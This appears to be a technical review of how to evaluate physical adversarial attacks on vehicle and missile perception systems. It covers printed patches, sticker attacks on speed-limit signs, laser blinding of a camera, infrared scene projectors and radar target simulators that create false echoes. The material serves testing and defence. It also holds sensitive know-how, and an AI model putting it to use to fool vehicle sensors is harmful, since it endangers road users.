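Printing changes an adversarial object's colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the median error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 colour-difference scale, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference that people notice. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average. They then computed one decal from colours the printer could produce and another from an idealised set. Compared with the idealised colours, the printable ones raised net attack success on three of six conventional segmentation networks, which label every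 pixel, and lowered it on two of four detectors. An evaluator therefore can't account for printing by subtracting a fixed amount from a digital result, and should measure the colours that the test's own printer and material produce.

Surface reflection depends on the material too. Glossy vinyl reflects the sun or sky at some angles, and the glare can wash out the pattern. Braunegg and colleagues printed on matte card, which largely avoids this, although the card was bent in about a quarter of their photographs. Road signs reflect headlight beams back towards the car, so a plain paper sheet that blends in with a sign by day can look dark against it at night.

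A flat sheet's apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle, measured from head-on. At 60°, a sheet 40 cm wide appears as wide as a 20 cm sheet viewed head-on.

The farther away an object is, the more the atmosphere reduces its contrast. Meteorologists can define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its original value. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, a pattern 50 metres away keeps 0.05^(50/200), or 47%, of its contrast.

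The lens blurs fine detail, and movement during the exposure blurs it further. The simulated camera in the decal study was stationary for every image, so the images have no motion blur.

The sensor then divides the view into pixels. A texel is one cell of the pattern's digital image, and the number of texels across one image pixel is

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

where *R* is the number of texels across the pattern, *s* is the pattern's width in metres, and *g* is the width of surface that one image pixel covers. Shrestha and colleagues used a pattern 256 texels across on a decal 2.0 metres wide. They set *g* to 0.056 metres, which corresponds to their camera looking straight down from about 40 metres:

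$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.2$$

Each pixel averages a block of about 7 by 7 texels, and the whole decal covers only about 36 by 36 pixels. A checkerboard with squares one texel wide would become plain grey. Stripes would need to be at least about one pixel (5.6 cm) wide to survive, and lens blur raises that minimum. The camera image therefore loses fine detail that fools a network given the original file.

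From twice the height, the decal covers 18 by 18 pixels. In the simulated tests, the success rate against one network fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. The same calculation applies to road signs. If a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sheet 40 cm wide covers about 15 pixels at a distance of 26 metres.

The renderer has to do this averaging too. If it instead takes each pixel's colour from a single texel, the image contains speckle that a real camera would not record, and the speckle flickers as the car moves. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this by blurring the pattern to suit *g* before they place it.

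Finally, the camera processes the image. Most colour sensors record one colour at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It may then adjust exposure, remove noise, sharpen and compress. How the simulator saves the image can also matter. Phute and colleagues found that Unreal Engine, on a Linux server with no display, saves images without the brightness encoding that Windows applies automatically. A grey surface that reflects 18% of the light should get a pixel value of about 46% of the maximum, but without the encoding it gets 18%. A detector may then miss objects because the image is too dark, whether or not there is an attack.

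### Measuring where a fixed patch works

An adversary who has stuck a sheet on a sign can't adapt it as a car approaches. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measure the operational envelope of such a patch, meaning the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Θ is the set of all conditions considered, and *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in condition θ. A condition specifies the direction the camera points, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and image offset.

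Yuan and Zhang photograph the clean object from many sides and reconstruct the scene with Gaussian splatting. They pick one viewpoint, the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with a standard attack. Placing the patch in the reconstruction is difficult because only one image shows it, from a single viewpoint. Many arrangements of Gaussians would reproduce that image, including some in which the patch floats in front of the object and appears to slide off it when the camera moves.

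Their software therefore recolours the blobs that already form the object's surface without moving them, and adds new blobs for fine detail. The new blobs start on a plane fitted to the front of the object and can move only slightly. The software adjusts all the blobs until the anchor view matches the attacked image inside the patch and the clean scene outside it. It also checks other viewpoints and penalises changes beyond the area the patch should cover.

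When Yuan and Zhang left out the new blobs, the error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. When they dropped the constraint that holds the blobs to the surface, this error fell to 0.115, but the depth error from other viewpoints grew. A close match in the anchor view therefore does not prove that the patch is in the right place.

They checked the method on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, with an average of about 305 images of each. They attached a printed patch to each object, photographed it from many positions, and rendered the reconstruction from the same positions. An attack counted as a success if an image classifier gave the object the wrong label chosen by the attacker. For comparison, they warped the flat pattern to fit each viewpoint and pasted it onto the clean reconstruction.

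| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Pasted | Embedded in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
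| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All images | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Yuan and Zhang define consistency as 100% minus the gap between the simulated and physical success rates. Over all images, it is 99.30% for the embedded patch and 93.54% for pasting. Pasting was least consistent close up and at steep angles, where the simulated success rate was 60% but the printed patches almost never worked. A likely reason is that the pasted pattern stayed too legible from the side.

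The 99.30% consistency overstates how closely the rendered results match the physical ones, because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. The average gap across the eight rows is 6 percentage points for the embedded patch and 19 for pasting. Embedding is clearly better overall, but beyond 3 metres it overestimated success by 15 to 17 points and pasting was more accurate. Equal success rates also don't mean that the same images succeeded. The consistency would still be 99.30% if the physical and rendered outcomes were unrelated and agreed on only about half the images. Yuan and Zhang don't report agreement image by image.

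They also did not keep calibration and validation separate. They used the photographs of these seven scenes both to show that the method works and to decide that it can be trusted at near and medium distances. They report no scenes held back to test that choice.

Yuan and Zhang's larger experiments covered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, with 2,457 rendered views of each scene. Attack success was generally highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away or to the side, while rolling the camera about its own axis made little difference. In the driving scenes, the range of views in which the attack worked was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Patches computed without allowing for changes in viewpoint worked almost only in the anchor view, so a test that uses them will make the system look safer than it is.

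The patterns are believable, but the exact rates should be treated with caution. The physical check covered one classifier and one type of attack, whereas the driving scenes involved detectors and attacks meant to make signs disappear. The check also found the largest errors beyond 3 metres, and cars usually see signs from farther away than that. The views varied one factor at a time, so they don't show what happens when a sign is both distant and at an angle. For the disappearance attacks, the baseline subtracted was the miss rate with no patch rather than with a control patch of the same size, so part of the measured effect may come from covering the sign.

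The method is limited to flat printed patches, mostly static scenes and ordinary colour cameras. It does not cover changes in light, weather, motion blur or surface reflection.

### Infrared, radar and lidar scenes

For other sensors, a scene can look perfectly realistic and still be useless. A thermal infrared camera responds to heat radiation, so the scene needs temperatures and material data. Summed over all wavelengths, the radiation leaving an opaque surface is proportional to

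$$\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,T_s^4$$

where *T* is the surface's temperature in kelvins and *T*ₛ that of the surroundings it reflects. Emissivity, ε, is the surface's emission as a share of the maximum possible at that temperature. Take a panel at 27 °C that reflects a sky with an effective temperature of −13 °C. A coating that lowers its emissivity from 0.95 to 0.85 makes it look about 3.5 °C colder, although its actual temperature is the same. A colourful printed pattern, on the other hand, vanishes from the thermal image if all its inks have the same emissivity and temperature. The scene model also needs recent history, such as whether the engine has been running and how long the sun has shone on the roof. Ordinary photographs supply none of this.

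Radar echoes depend on shape, orientation and how well the material conducts electricity. Three small metal triangles joined at right angles form a corner reflector, which sends a radar beam straight back. Its radar cross-section, a measure of echo strength, is at most

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi a^4}{3\lambda^2}$$

where *a* is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, λ is 3.9 mm, and a reflector with 10 cm edges has a cross-section of about 28 square metres, comparable with that of a whole car. In a camera image it would be a minor detail. A radar scene also has to include echoes that bounce off the road or a guardrail on the way.

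A lidar scene needs each surface's reflectivity at the laser's wavelength, which can't be inferred from its visible colour. It also needs the directions of the beams, because every point in the cloud lies along one of them. Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate attacks by moving, deleting or adding points in the data from CARLA's lidar, without changing the simulated scene itself. One attack can move points a limited distance in any direction, whereas a real object in the beam's path or a mistimed laser pulse would normally change only the distance measured along the beam. As with pixel attacks on camera images, the results don't show whether anyone could build an object with the same effect. To test a physical object, the evaluator has to put it in the scene before the simulator traces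 the beams, so that it also hides whatever is behind it.

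## Presenting the scene to a physical camera or infrared sensor

Evaluators can show a synthetic scene to a real camera on a screen or through a projector, or inject it as data behind the image sensor. Each method leaves out something that an adversarial effect may depend on.

### Showing the scene or injecting it

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 77 studies on camera security and robustness, describes how an image passes through a camera. The lens focuses light through a grid of colour filters onto the sensor, and a circuit turns the light readings into numbers, often row by row. The sensor chip may then correct faulty pixels and merge short and long exposures into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image, which keeps detail in both bright and dark areas. A cable carries the data to the image signal processor, which produces the finished colour image and often shrinks it before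 sending it to the detector. Software also uses the latest images to set the exposure for the next ones.

Injection bypasses every step before the point where the data enter. Injected raw sensor values still go through the image signal processor, but finished colour images skip it. In both cases, setting a shorter exposure does not darken the next image unless the simulator responds to the exposure command. A test with a simulated lamp can therefore miss a real failure, such as the camera darkening the whole image until a sign disappears. Injection can also cause a failure that would not occur with a real camera, because a fine pattern that the lens would have blurred reaches the detector intact.

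A screen keeps the whole camera in the test, but the camera also records the screen's own flaws.

| Adversarial condition | Scene on a screen | Injected data |
|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern on an object | Passes through the real camera, with the screen's colours and pixels | Only as realistic as the model of the lens and sensor |
| Lamp or laser aimed at the lens | Screen is too dim; the bench needs the real light | Missed unless the model includes flare, saturation and exposure control |
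| Flickering light that puts stripes in the image | Screen refresh interferes; the bench needs the real light | Missed unless the model reads the sensor row by row |
| Pattern that appears only when software shrinks the image | Covered, if the pattern survives the screen and lens | Covered only if the data enter before the shrinking step |
| False data on the camera cable | Not covered | Reproduced directly |

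Missile testers have weighed the same choice between projection and injection for decades. In *Infrared Scene Generation, Projection, and Blending with Radio Frequency Energies*, a 1996 paper from the US Navy's laboratory at China Lake, Amundson prefers projection because injection bypasses some or all of the seeker, the part of a missile that finds and follows the target. Amundson also warns that any single technique can bias an evaluation with its own artefacts, and recommends comparing several, including flights in which an aircraft carries the seeker without launching it. On a bench, evaluators can both project and inject the same clean and attacked scenes. If an attack works only when injected, the lens or sensor may be removing it, or the screen may be failing to reproduce it. Evaluators can find out which by putting a printed copy of the attack in front of the camera.

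### Why a smartphone is a poor stand-in for a car camera

A bench includes the deployed system's real optics only if it uses the same camera. Kühr and colleagues list thirteen studies that used smartphone cameras for their physical experiments, and others that used professional or semi-professional cameras.

These cameras differ from a car's in ways that can change the result of an attack. Sensor area affects image quality, and in these studies it ranges from 32 mm² in an iPhone 8 Plus to 332 mm² in one Canon camera. Car cameras often have unusual colour filters that leave some pixels clear, so that those pixels respond to all colours. Many also have HDR and circuits that suppress the flicker of LED lamps. Phones process images to look good to people, whereas a car camera's settings should suit the car's detector. Some attacks use sound to shake a movable lens, so success against a phone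 is weak evidence that they would work on a car camera with a fixed lens.

Kühr and colleagues placed a stop sign 10 metres from a camera and aimed an ordinary rangefinder's laser at the lens from just below the sign.

| Condition | Confidence for the stop sign | Confidence for a false "train" |
|---|---|---|
| No laser | 0.9996 | Not reported by the detector |
| Laser, HDR off | Sign not detected | 0.9923 |
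| Laser, HDR on | 0.9895 | 0.9672 |

An evaluator whose camera lacked HDR would have recorded a missed sign, an error that HDR prevented in this test. HDR did not stop the detector from reporting a train in place of a building. The test used one scene and one laser, so it doesn't show how well HDR protects against blinding in general.

One test bench costs about $70 and consists of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, with a wide-angle camera module. It saves the image from each exposure before and after it passes through the image signal processor, so an evaluator can find the step at which a pattern gains or loses its effect. The module is not a car camera, but the bench uses a standard interface that accepts other cameras.

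### What a screen adds to the scene

Setting up a screen begins with the size of the picture. An object of width *W* at a distance *D* must appear on a screen at distance *d* with the width

$$w = \frac{W\,d}{D}$$

A 60 cm sign 30 metres away should be 1 cm wide on a screen half a metre from the lens. The simulator has to draw the scene from the exact position of the lens, or the perspective will be wrong.

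An ordinary monitor reaches a luminance of about 300 candelas per square metre, while white paper in full sun reaches roughly 30,000. A camera filming the monitor compensates with a longer exposure, which adds blur, or more amplification, which adds noise. A typical monitor's white is also only about 1,000 times as bright as its black, far less than the range of a sunlit street with deep shadows. To measure the effect, evaluators can show a series of grey steps on the screen, put a printed copy in daylight, and compare the camera's exposure times, noise and raw pixel values for the two.

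A screen mixes red, green and blue light to match colours as the human eye perceives them. Printed ink that looks identical to a person can reflect a different mix of wavelengths, so a camera with unusual filters may record the two differently. Photographing a colour chart on the screen and in print with the actual camera shows whether it does.

A camera facing a screen samples the screen's pixel grid with its own, and two grids of nearly equal spacing produce moiré, a pattern of false bands. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is half a metre from the screen, each camera pixel covers 0.5 mm, or two pixels of a monitor with a 0.25 mm spacing. If each screen pixel instead spanned 1.05 camera pixels, bands could appear every 21 camera pixels. Kühr and colleagues cite an attack that uses moiré deliberately to cause misclassification, so accidental moiré might do the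 same. To check for moiré, an evaluator can display plain grey and rotate the camera slightly, which changes the spacing or direction of any moiré bands. Defocusing the screen slightly removes the bands, but may also remove the detail of an adversarial pattern.

**Refresh and exposure.** Many screens control their brightness by pulsing the backlight. If the backlight pulses 200 times a second and the camera exposes each row for 8 milliseconds, some rows catch two pulses and others only one, which leaves bright and dark stripes across the image. A 10-millisecond exposure would catch two pulses in every row. The screen also updates its picture, typically 60 times a second, and an exposure that spans an update blends two successive pictures. Testers can detect the stripes by filming a plain grey screen for a few hundred frames and plotting the brightness of each row, and the blending by filming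 a line moving across the screen.

**Focus.** A car camera focuses on distant objects, so a nearby screen is blurred. For a lens focused at infinity, the width of the blur in pixels is

$$b = \frac{f A}{d}$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *A* the diameter of the lens opening. With *f* = 1,000 and an opening of 3 mm, the blur is 6 pixels at half a metre, while the sign in the example is only 20 pixels wide. At 3 metres the blur falls to 1 pixel, but the screen then has to be 2.8 metres wide to fill a 50° view. An extra lens can make a near screen appear distant, although it adds distortions of its own. For seekers with a very wide view, Ewing, in *The Advanced Guided Weapon Testbed (AGWT) at the Air Force Research Laboratory* (2010), describes a 4-metre dome on which ten projectors produce an image 220° wide and 135° high. To check focus, an evaluator can compare the sharpness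 of a black-and-white edge on the screen with that of a real edge at the intended distance.

Everything on a flat screen is at the same distance. Software that judges distance from an object's size and its position on the road can still work, but a stereo camera, which compares two viewpoints, will measure the distance to the screen. The bench therefore can't show whether a stereo system would recognise a flat cardboard car as a decoy. Testers can check for this problem by showing a car at several simulated distances and comparing those distances with the ones the system reports.

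Before testing any attack, evaluators should show the clean scene, a blank screen and a noise pattern. If the system misses objects in the clean scene, the bench may be at fault. A detection on a blank screen must come from something other than the displayed image, such as a reflection or the screen's frame. The noise pattern, shown at the same size and position as the adversarial pattern, serves as a control. In the test by Langer and colleagues, plain images revealed that brightness alone could switch off the Tesla's high beam.

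### A screen that shows only the patch

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by keeping the scene real and showing only the adversarial pattern on a screen. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, did this for patches that hide a person from a detector. They stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and placed a screen in front of each. They could then change the patch without reprinting it or moving anything, and the cut-outs, unlike live volunteers, would not shift between trials.

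For each patch, they filmed the cut-out, ran the frames through the detector, took the highest detection score in each frame and averaged the scores. They repeated this with a black screen and with random noise. They filmed at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at viewing angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° up or down.

The researchers tested whether patches built from larger areas of uniform colour lose less of their effect with distance than an older design. They first pasted the patches into photographs and measured the average precision of YOLOv2, the detector they had attacked. The score without a patch was 100% by definition, because the detector's predictions on the unpatched photographs served as the correct answers.

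| Pasted patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 92% |
| Older patch | 25% |
| New patch, version 1 | 22% |
| New patch, version 2 | 16% |

Noise alone therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 84-point drop under the best patch.

On the bench, the new patches lowered the detection score more than the older one did at most distances and angles, but the results were erratic, with large jumps between neighbouring distances. Detection scores also fell with distance when the screen was blank, so a low score at 9 metres is hard to interpret without the blank-screen score from the same spot.

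In the digital tests, the new patches were pasted into photographs and transferred well to some detectors that the researchers had not attacked, cutting the precision of one small model to between 27% and 34%. But in the physical tests on the bench, Bagley and colleagues found the transfer too weak to report. Patches carried by real people failed to prevent detection in most of the positions and rotations tried.

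This protocol is good for ranking patches under equal conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often a printed patch would succeed. The average score isn't an attack success rate. The screen also emits light, unlike a printed patch, and the researchers dropped the usual restriction to printable colours because they didn't need it for a screen.

### The Hagen traffic-sign bench

For the bachelor's thesis *Einsatz von Hardware-in-the-loop Systemen zur Evaluation der IT-Sicherheit von visuellen Fahrassistenzsystemen* at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Jendrny worked with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security to build a bench that showed the whole scene on a screen. A commercial traffic-sign recognition system and a high-resolution webcam faced the same screen. The commercial system received a simulated speed signal and reported its results over a vehicle data network, while five neural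 networks classified the webcam images. After testing attacks on the screen, Jendrny tried some of them on real signs.

Jendrny photographed 72 speed-limit signs and pasted the cut-out signs into photographs of roads. To check the bench, Jendrny ran the clean signs through the networks five times, using three screens, three backgrounds and several times of day. The networks read between 69 and 72 signs correctly each time, and the commercial system, tested once, read 70. Screen refresh and reflections therefore had little effect on how well the systems read clean signs, but this doesn't prove that the screen reproduced the finer detail of an attack.

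The attack software identified the pixels that most influenced a network's answer and set each one to its brightest or darkest value. Jendrny used ten networks or combinations of networks to choose the pixels, and changed 1% to 5% of the pixels. With 72 signs, this gave 3,600 trials for each of the six systems, or 21,600 in all.

| Share of pixels changed | Errors by the commercial system |
|---|---|
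| 1% | 170 of 720 (24%) |
| 5% | 584 of 720 (81%) |
| All levels from 1% to 5% | 2,068 of 3,600 (57%) |

The 57% error rate includes the two signs that the system misread without an attack, so it is not quite an attack success rate. Excluding those signs' 100 trials puts the rate between 56% and 59%. A two-second silence also counted as an error, so the figure combines missed and misread signs. The test had no control in which the same number of pixels changed at random, so the net attack success is unknown.

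Patterns that altered a few large areas of the sign seem to have worked better than those that altered many small ones. Two of the networks shrink each sign to 32 by 32 pixels, and attacks computed on them produced the larger areas. The pattern from one of these networks caused the commercial system to make errors in 298 of 360 trials, compared with 122 of 360 for the pattern from a network with a larger input. The screen and lens probably preserve larger areas better, though the networks also differed in other ways.

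For the physical test, Jendrny started with the twelve attacks that changed only 1% of the pixels and caused errors in all six systems. Seven used signs that at least one system had misread when clean, and two of the other five were identical, which left four attacks, all on 30 km/h signs. Jendrny used thirteen black or white stickers, each 1.5 cm square, to copy each attack onto a real sign, and hung the sign where the screen had been.

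The commercial system recognised none of the four altered signs, although it recognised an unaltered control sign every time. Three networks read all four as 80 km/h, and another misread three. The remaining network read all four correctly, even the one whose attack had been computed on it. All 24 combinations of attack and system had caused an error on the screen, and 19 did so with stickers.

These results are good evidence that testing on a screen can identify attacks worth trying on real objects. They don't show how often attacks in general transfer, because these four were the most effective of thousands. Jendrny also didn't apply stickers for attacks that had failed on the screen, so the bench's rate of missed attacks is unknown. The signs hung indoors at a fixed distance, whereas a car would pass them outdoors at speed.

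### How infrared projectors work

A thermal camera pointed at an ordinary monitor records a warm rectangle, whatever picture is on the screen. Infrared benches therefore use projectors that emit the scene in infrared. Optics called a collimator make the projected image appear infinitely far away.

Projector makers state brightness as apparent temperature, the temperature at which a blackbody (an ideal emitter) would produce the same signal in the sensor. The projector itself need not be that hot. If a projector emits only a narrow band of wavelengths, its apparent temperature also depends on the sensor, as *Effective and apparent temperature calculations and performance analysis* (2010) explains for infrared LEDs. A sensor whose filter blocks part of that band will register a lower temperature.

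A resistor array is a grid of tiny heating elements, one for each pixel, that emit infrared when current passes through them. Bryant and Solomon, in an overview from the mid-2000s, give a maximum apparent temperature of 700 to 800 K for wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometres. The elements glow continuously, so the image doesn't flicker. But they take about 5 milliseconds to heat or cool, an entire frame at 200 frames per second, so a fast-moving object can leave a smear.

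A micromirror device has a tilting mirror for each pixel, and a separate infrared source lights the mirrors. Each mirror reflects light either into the optics or away from them, and the share of time it reflects light into them sets the pixel's brightness. Finer brightness steps take longer to produce. The devices that Bryant and Solomon describe produced 256 levels at 200 frames per second, or 1,024 levels at 60. If the sensor's exposure covers only part of a mirror's cycle, the sensor records the wrong temperature.

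The number of brightness levels matters because infrared brightness rises steeply with temperature. At a wavelength of 4 micrometres, a surface at 700 K radiates about 950 times as much as one at 300 K. If a projector divides that brightness range into 256 equally spaced levels, the first level above 300 K is about 345 K, so a coating that makes a panel look 3.5 degrees colder would be invisible. With 65,536 levels, the first step is about 0.4 K.

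Resistor arrays are also non-uniform. Ewing reports that the output of their elements can vary by 10 to 20% at the same voltage, and that correction reduces this to a percent or two. To make the correction, engineers drive each element at a series of levels, measure its output with an infrared camera, and store a table of adjustments for it. At 300 K and 4 micrometres, a 10% difference in radiation corresponds to a temperature difference of 2.5 K, and a 1% difference to 0.25 K. A good thermal camera can detect the smaller difference, so some non-uniformity may remain visible after correction.

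Correction also reduces an array's temperature range, because the strongest elements have to match weaker ones. The manufacturer Santa Barbara Infrared specifies a range of 285 to 675 K for one of its arrays without correction, and 290 to 650 K with it.

The equivalent of the plain grey test is to project a uniform scene at several temperatures. If the evaluator then turns the sensor slightly, flaws from the projector move across the image, while flaws from the sensor stay in place.

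### From KHILS to current projectors

Much of this technology comes from the Kinetic Kill Vehicle Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator (KHILS), a US Air Force laboratory at Eglin in Florida. Work on it began in 1986, with the aim of testing interceptors that destroy missiles by colliding with them. Murrer, Thompson and Coker recount its first twelve years in *Recent Technology Developments for the Kinetic Kill Vehicle Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator (KHILS)*. Early infrared benches used heated sources with cut-out shapes and motorised apertures, which were adequate for seekers that followed a single hot point but not for those that analysed an image. In 1992 KHILS ran closed-loop tests with a resistor array of 128 by 128 pixels, and by 1998 it had arrays of 512 by 512 that ran at 120 frames per second.

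The engineers ran into problems that still apply. To get enough usable arrays, they had to limit the stronger elements to the output of the weakest acceptable ones. This left a ratio of 639:1 between the brightest and dimmest output, short of the 1,000:1 target. They also found that graphics computers could miss a small hot spot that fell between the sampling points within a pixel, which made a distant target flicker. Taking 64 samples per pixel kept the error below 1%. Without this correction, a seeker might lose a target because of the renderer rather than a decoy.

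According to Murrer and colleagues, the accepted minimum is two projector pixels per sensor pixel in each direction. A 512 by 512 projector array could therefore fill the view of a 256 by 256 sensor. A 640 by 512 sensor, a common size today, would need a 1,280 by 1,024 array.

The Army and Navy built similar benches in a joint programme with the Air Force. According to Amundson, the Army's laboratory at Redstone Arsenal led the work on generating scenes, Eglin on resistor arrays, and China Lake on combining infrared with radar signals. The typical specification allowed a delay of at most three frames (0.03 seconds at 100 frames per second) between a seeker's movement and the matching change in the scene. Amundson expected this delay to have no measurable effect, since even fast missiles take about 0.1 seconds to respond. A longer delay could cause tracking errors that look like the effect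 of an attack.

Resistor arrays are still sold, and they are now larger. Santa Barbara Infrared's *scene projectors* include one with 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and another whose temperature range starts at 50 K, for scenes against cold space. Conference abstracts from SPIE, the optics society, describe a wide model for the Navy's laboratory at Patuxent River. LED arrays, such as the one in *512 × 512, 100 Hz Mid-Wave Infrared LED Microdisplay System* (2016), can project hotter objects. The fastest projector in the table is a micromirror device, Physical Sciences Inc.'s *Flickerless, DMD-based Infrared Scene Projector* (2026).

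| Projector | Pixels | Highest frame rate | Highest apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor array, Santa Barbara Infrared | 512 × 512 or 800 × 800 | 200 per second | 675 K |
| Wide resistor array, US Navy | 1,536 × 768 | 100 per second (200 for part of the array) | 600 K |
| LED array, 2016 | 512 × 512 | 100 per second | 1,350 K, cooled to 77 K |
| Micromirror device, Physical Sciences Inc. | 768 × 1,024 | 22,700 per second | 1,000 or 1,800 K, depending on the light source |

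Physical Sciences Inc. also specifies 16-bit brightness and says that its device needs neither non-uniformity correction nor synchronisation with the sensor. That would remove the main drawbacks of older micromirror projectors. Evaluators should still run the uniform-scene test with their own sensor, and they can use the full frame rate only if the scene generator produces frames that fast.

Flares and engine exhausts can be hotter than any of these projectors can show, but they usually fill only a small part of the image. To simulate them, KHILS added six steerable lasers to its resistor array, which reach apparent temperatures of up to 3,200 K. Prineas, Bellus and colleagues calculate in *Next Generation 1024x1024 Individually Addressable Mid-Infrared LED Arrays* that, with better cooling, their array could exceed 2,500 K in about 1% of its pixels. They have demonstrated 300 K with the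 whole array lit and little loss of output from heating. Walker (2026) proposes in *Multi-Band Infrared Emitter Architecture for Large-Format Local Area Scene Projection* a small LED emitter that projects onto only a few of the sensor's pixels. An evaluator could use one to add a moving hot spot without replacing a bench's main projector.

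## Presenting the scene to radar, lidar and several sensors at once

A camera only receives light, so a screen can supply its input. Radar and lidar rely on echoes of their own signals, so a bench for these sensors has to return an echo of each signal with the correct timing, direction and strength.

### How a radar target simulator works

A radar target simulator makes a radar report an object that isn't there. In the method described by Diewald, Nuss and colleagues (2021) in *Arbitrary Angle of Arrival in Radar Target Simulation*, an antenna in front of the radar picks up its signal. The simulator converts the signal to a lower frequency, delays it, shifts its frequency and weakens it, then converts it back to the higher frequency range and transmits it to the radar.

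The delay sets the distance of the virtual object:

$$\tau = \frac{2R}{c}$$

Here *R* is the distance and *c* the speed of light. A target at 50 metres needs a delay of about 333 nanoseconds (ns). The frequency shift sets the speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect):

$$f_D = \frac{2 f v}{c}$$

At a radar frequency of 77 GHz and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the Doppler shift is about 5.1 kHz. The echo's amplitude is proportional to √σ/*R*², where σ is the target's radar cross-section and *R* is its distance. For the same target at twice the distance, the simulated echo should therefore have a quarter of the amplitude, or a sixteenth of the power.

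The delay has to change at a rate that matches the simulated speed. After approaching for two seconds at 10 m/s, the virtual object should be 20 metres closer and the delay 133 ns shorter. If the delay stays the same, the radar measures a closing speed but a constant range, and its tracking software may discard the object.

The simulator's electronics also delay the signal. If this delay is 100 ns, the simulator cannot present targets nearer than about 15 metres, because their echoes would have to leave before it had finished processing the signal. For the target at 50 metres, with the antenna 1 metre from the radar, the signal spends about 7 ns in the air and 100 ns in the electronics, so the simulator adds the remaining 227 ns. Such a bench can test whether a car detects a pedestrian in time to brake from high speed, but not what happens in the last few metres.

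Some simulators set the distance with a frequency offset instead. This works with radars that transmit a steadily rising frequency and compare each echo with the frequency they are sending at that moment. The radar that Diewald and colleagues tested swept through 1 GHz in 41 microseconds, so an echo from 50 metres away is 8.1 MHz below the frequency being sent when it arrives. However, a given offset produces the right distance at only one sweep rate. If a radar varies its sweep rate to protect against jamming, the simulator will make the virtual car jump back and forth even when the radar is working correctly.

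### Why direction is hard to simulate

The simulated echo reaches the radar from wherever the simulator's antenna stands. Engineers can move the antenna on a mechanical arm, but this limits the number of targets and how fast they can cross the radar's view. They can also switch between many fixed antennas, but the target then jumps from one position to the next.

Diewald and colleagues simulated a target between two fixed antennas by sending the same echo from both. If the antennas are close enough together, the radar can't separate the echoes and detects one object between the antennas, closer to the one sending the stronger echo. Changing the echoes' relative strength moves the simulated target smoothly from side to side.

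Both echoes must appear at the same distance and speed. The antennas must be no farther apart than the radar's angular resolution, or the radar may report two objects. The waves must also arrive in step. At 77 GHz, they cancel if one antenna is about 1 millimetre farther from the radar than the other. The researchers therefore adjusted one delay in steps of 0.025 ns until the error in direction was smallest. After this adjustment, with antennas 8.8° apart and a radar that could resolve 17.5°, the largest error was 0.2°, or about 17 cm at a distance of 50 metres.

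In *Two-Dimensional Arbitrary Angle of Arrival in Radar Target Simulation*, Diewald, Nuss and colleagues (2022) extended the method to height by using four antennas in a square. They measured 30 positions and found calibration harder, because all four waves have to be in phase at once but the procedure can compare only two at a time.

The bench needs more antennas to test radars with finer angular resolution. A radar with 1° resolution and a 120° field of view would require about 120 antennas, spaced 17 millimetres apart if they stood 1 metre away. Li, Sun and Fan (2026), in *Flexible Multi-Target Angular Emulation*, worked on this problem for mobile-phone masts that double as radars. They measured how each bench antenna affects each mast antenna, then calculated signals that cancel the unwanted paths, so that each mast antenna receives its own signal. They demonstrated this with 32 antennas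 at 3.5 GHz, a much lower frequency than car radar uses.

The method covers only point targets in direct line of sight. This is a serious limitation for testing decoys, because a real car reflects from many places and a metal corner reflector from practically one. A bench that represents both as single points of equal strength makes them identical, so it can't test whether the radar would distinguish them.

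### Separating the bench's targets from the attack

Diewald and colleagues say that a radar target simulator works by deceiving the radar, which is also what an adversary would do. In an adversarial test, the radar therefore receives some false echoes that represent real cars and pedestrians and others that are part of the attack. The hostile signal should have its own transmitter and log, and evaluators should run all four combinations of simulated scene and attack, with each switched on or off.

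| Bench targets | Hostile signal | What the run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Echoes from the bench's frame and walls |
| On | Off | Ghosts made by the simulator, and which cases are attackable |
| Off | On | False objects caused by the hostile signal |
| On | On | Whether the hostile signal hides or moves the legitimate targets |

The run without a hostile signal matters because simulators themselves produce false objects, or ghosts. When Diewald and colleagues simulated four objects, extra ones appeared behind them. The signal had bounced in the cables between the antennas and the electronics, and each trip added to the apparent distance. A longer cable would move such a ghost, but not a false object from a separate hostile transmitter.

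The simulator should still be receiving when only the hostile signal is on. It can pick up that signal and send back delayed copies, which would make the attack look stronger than it is.

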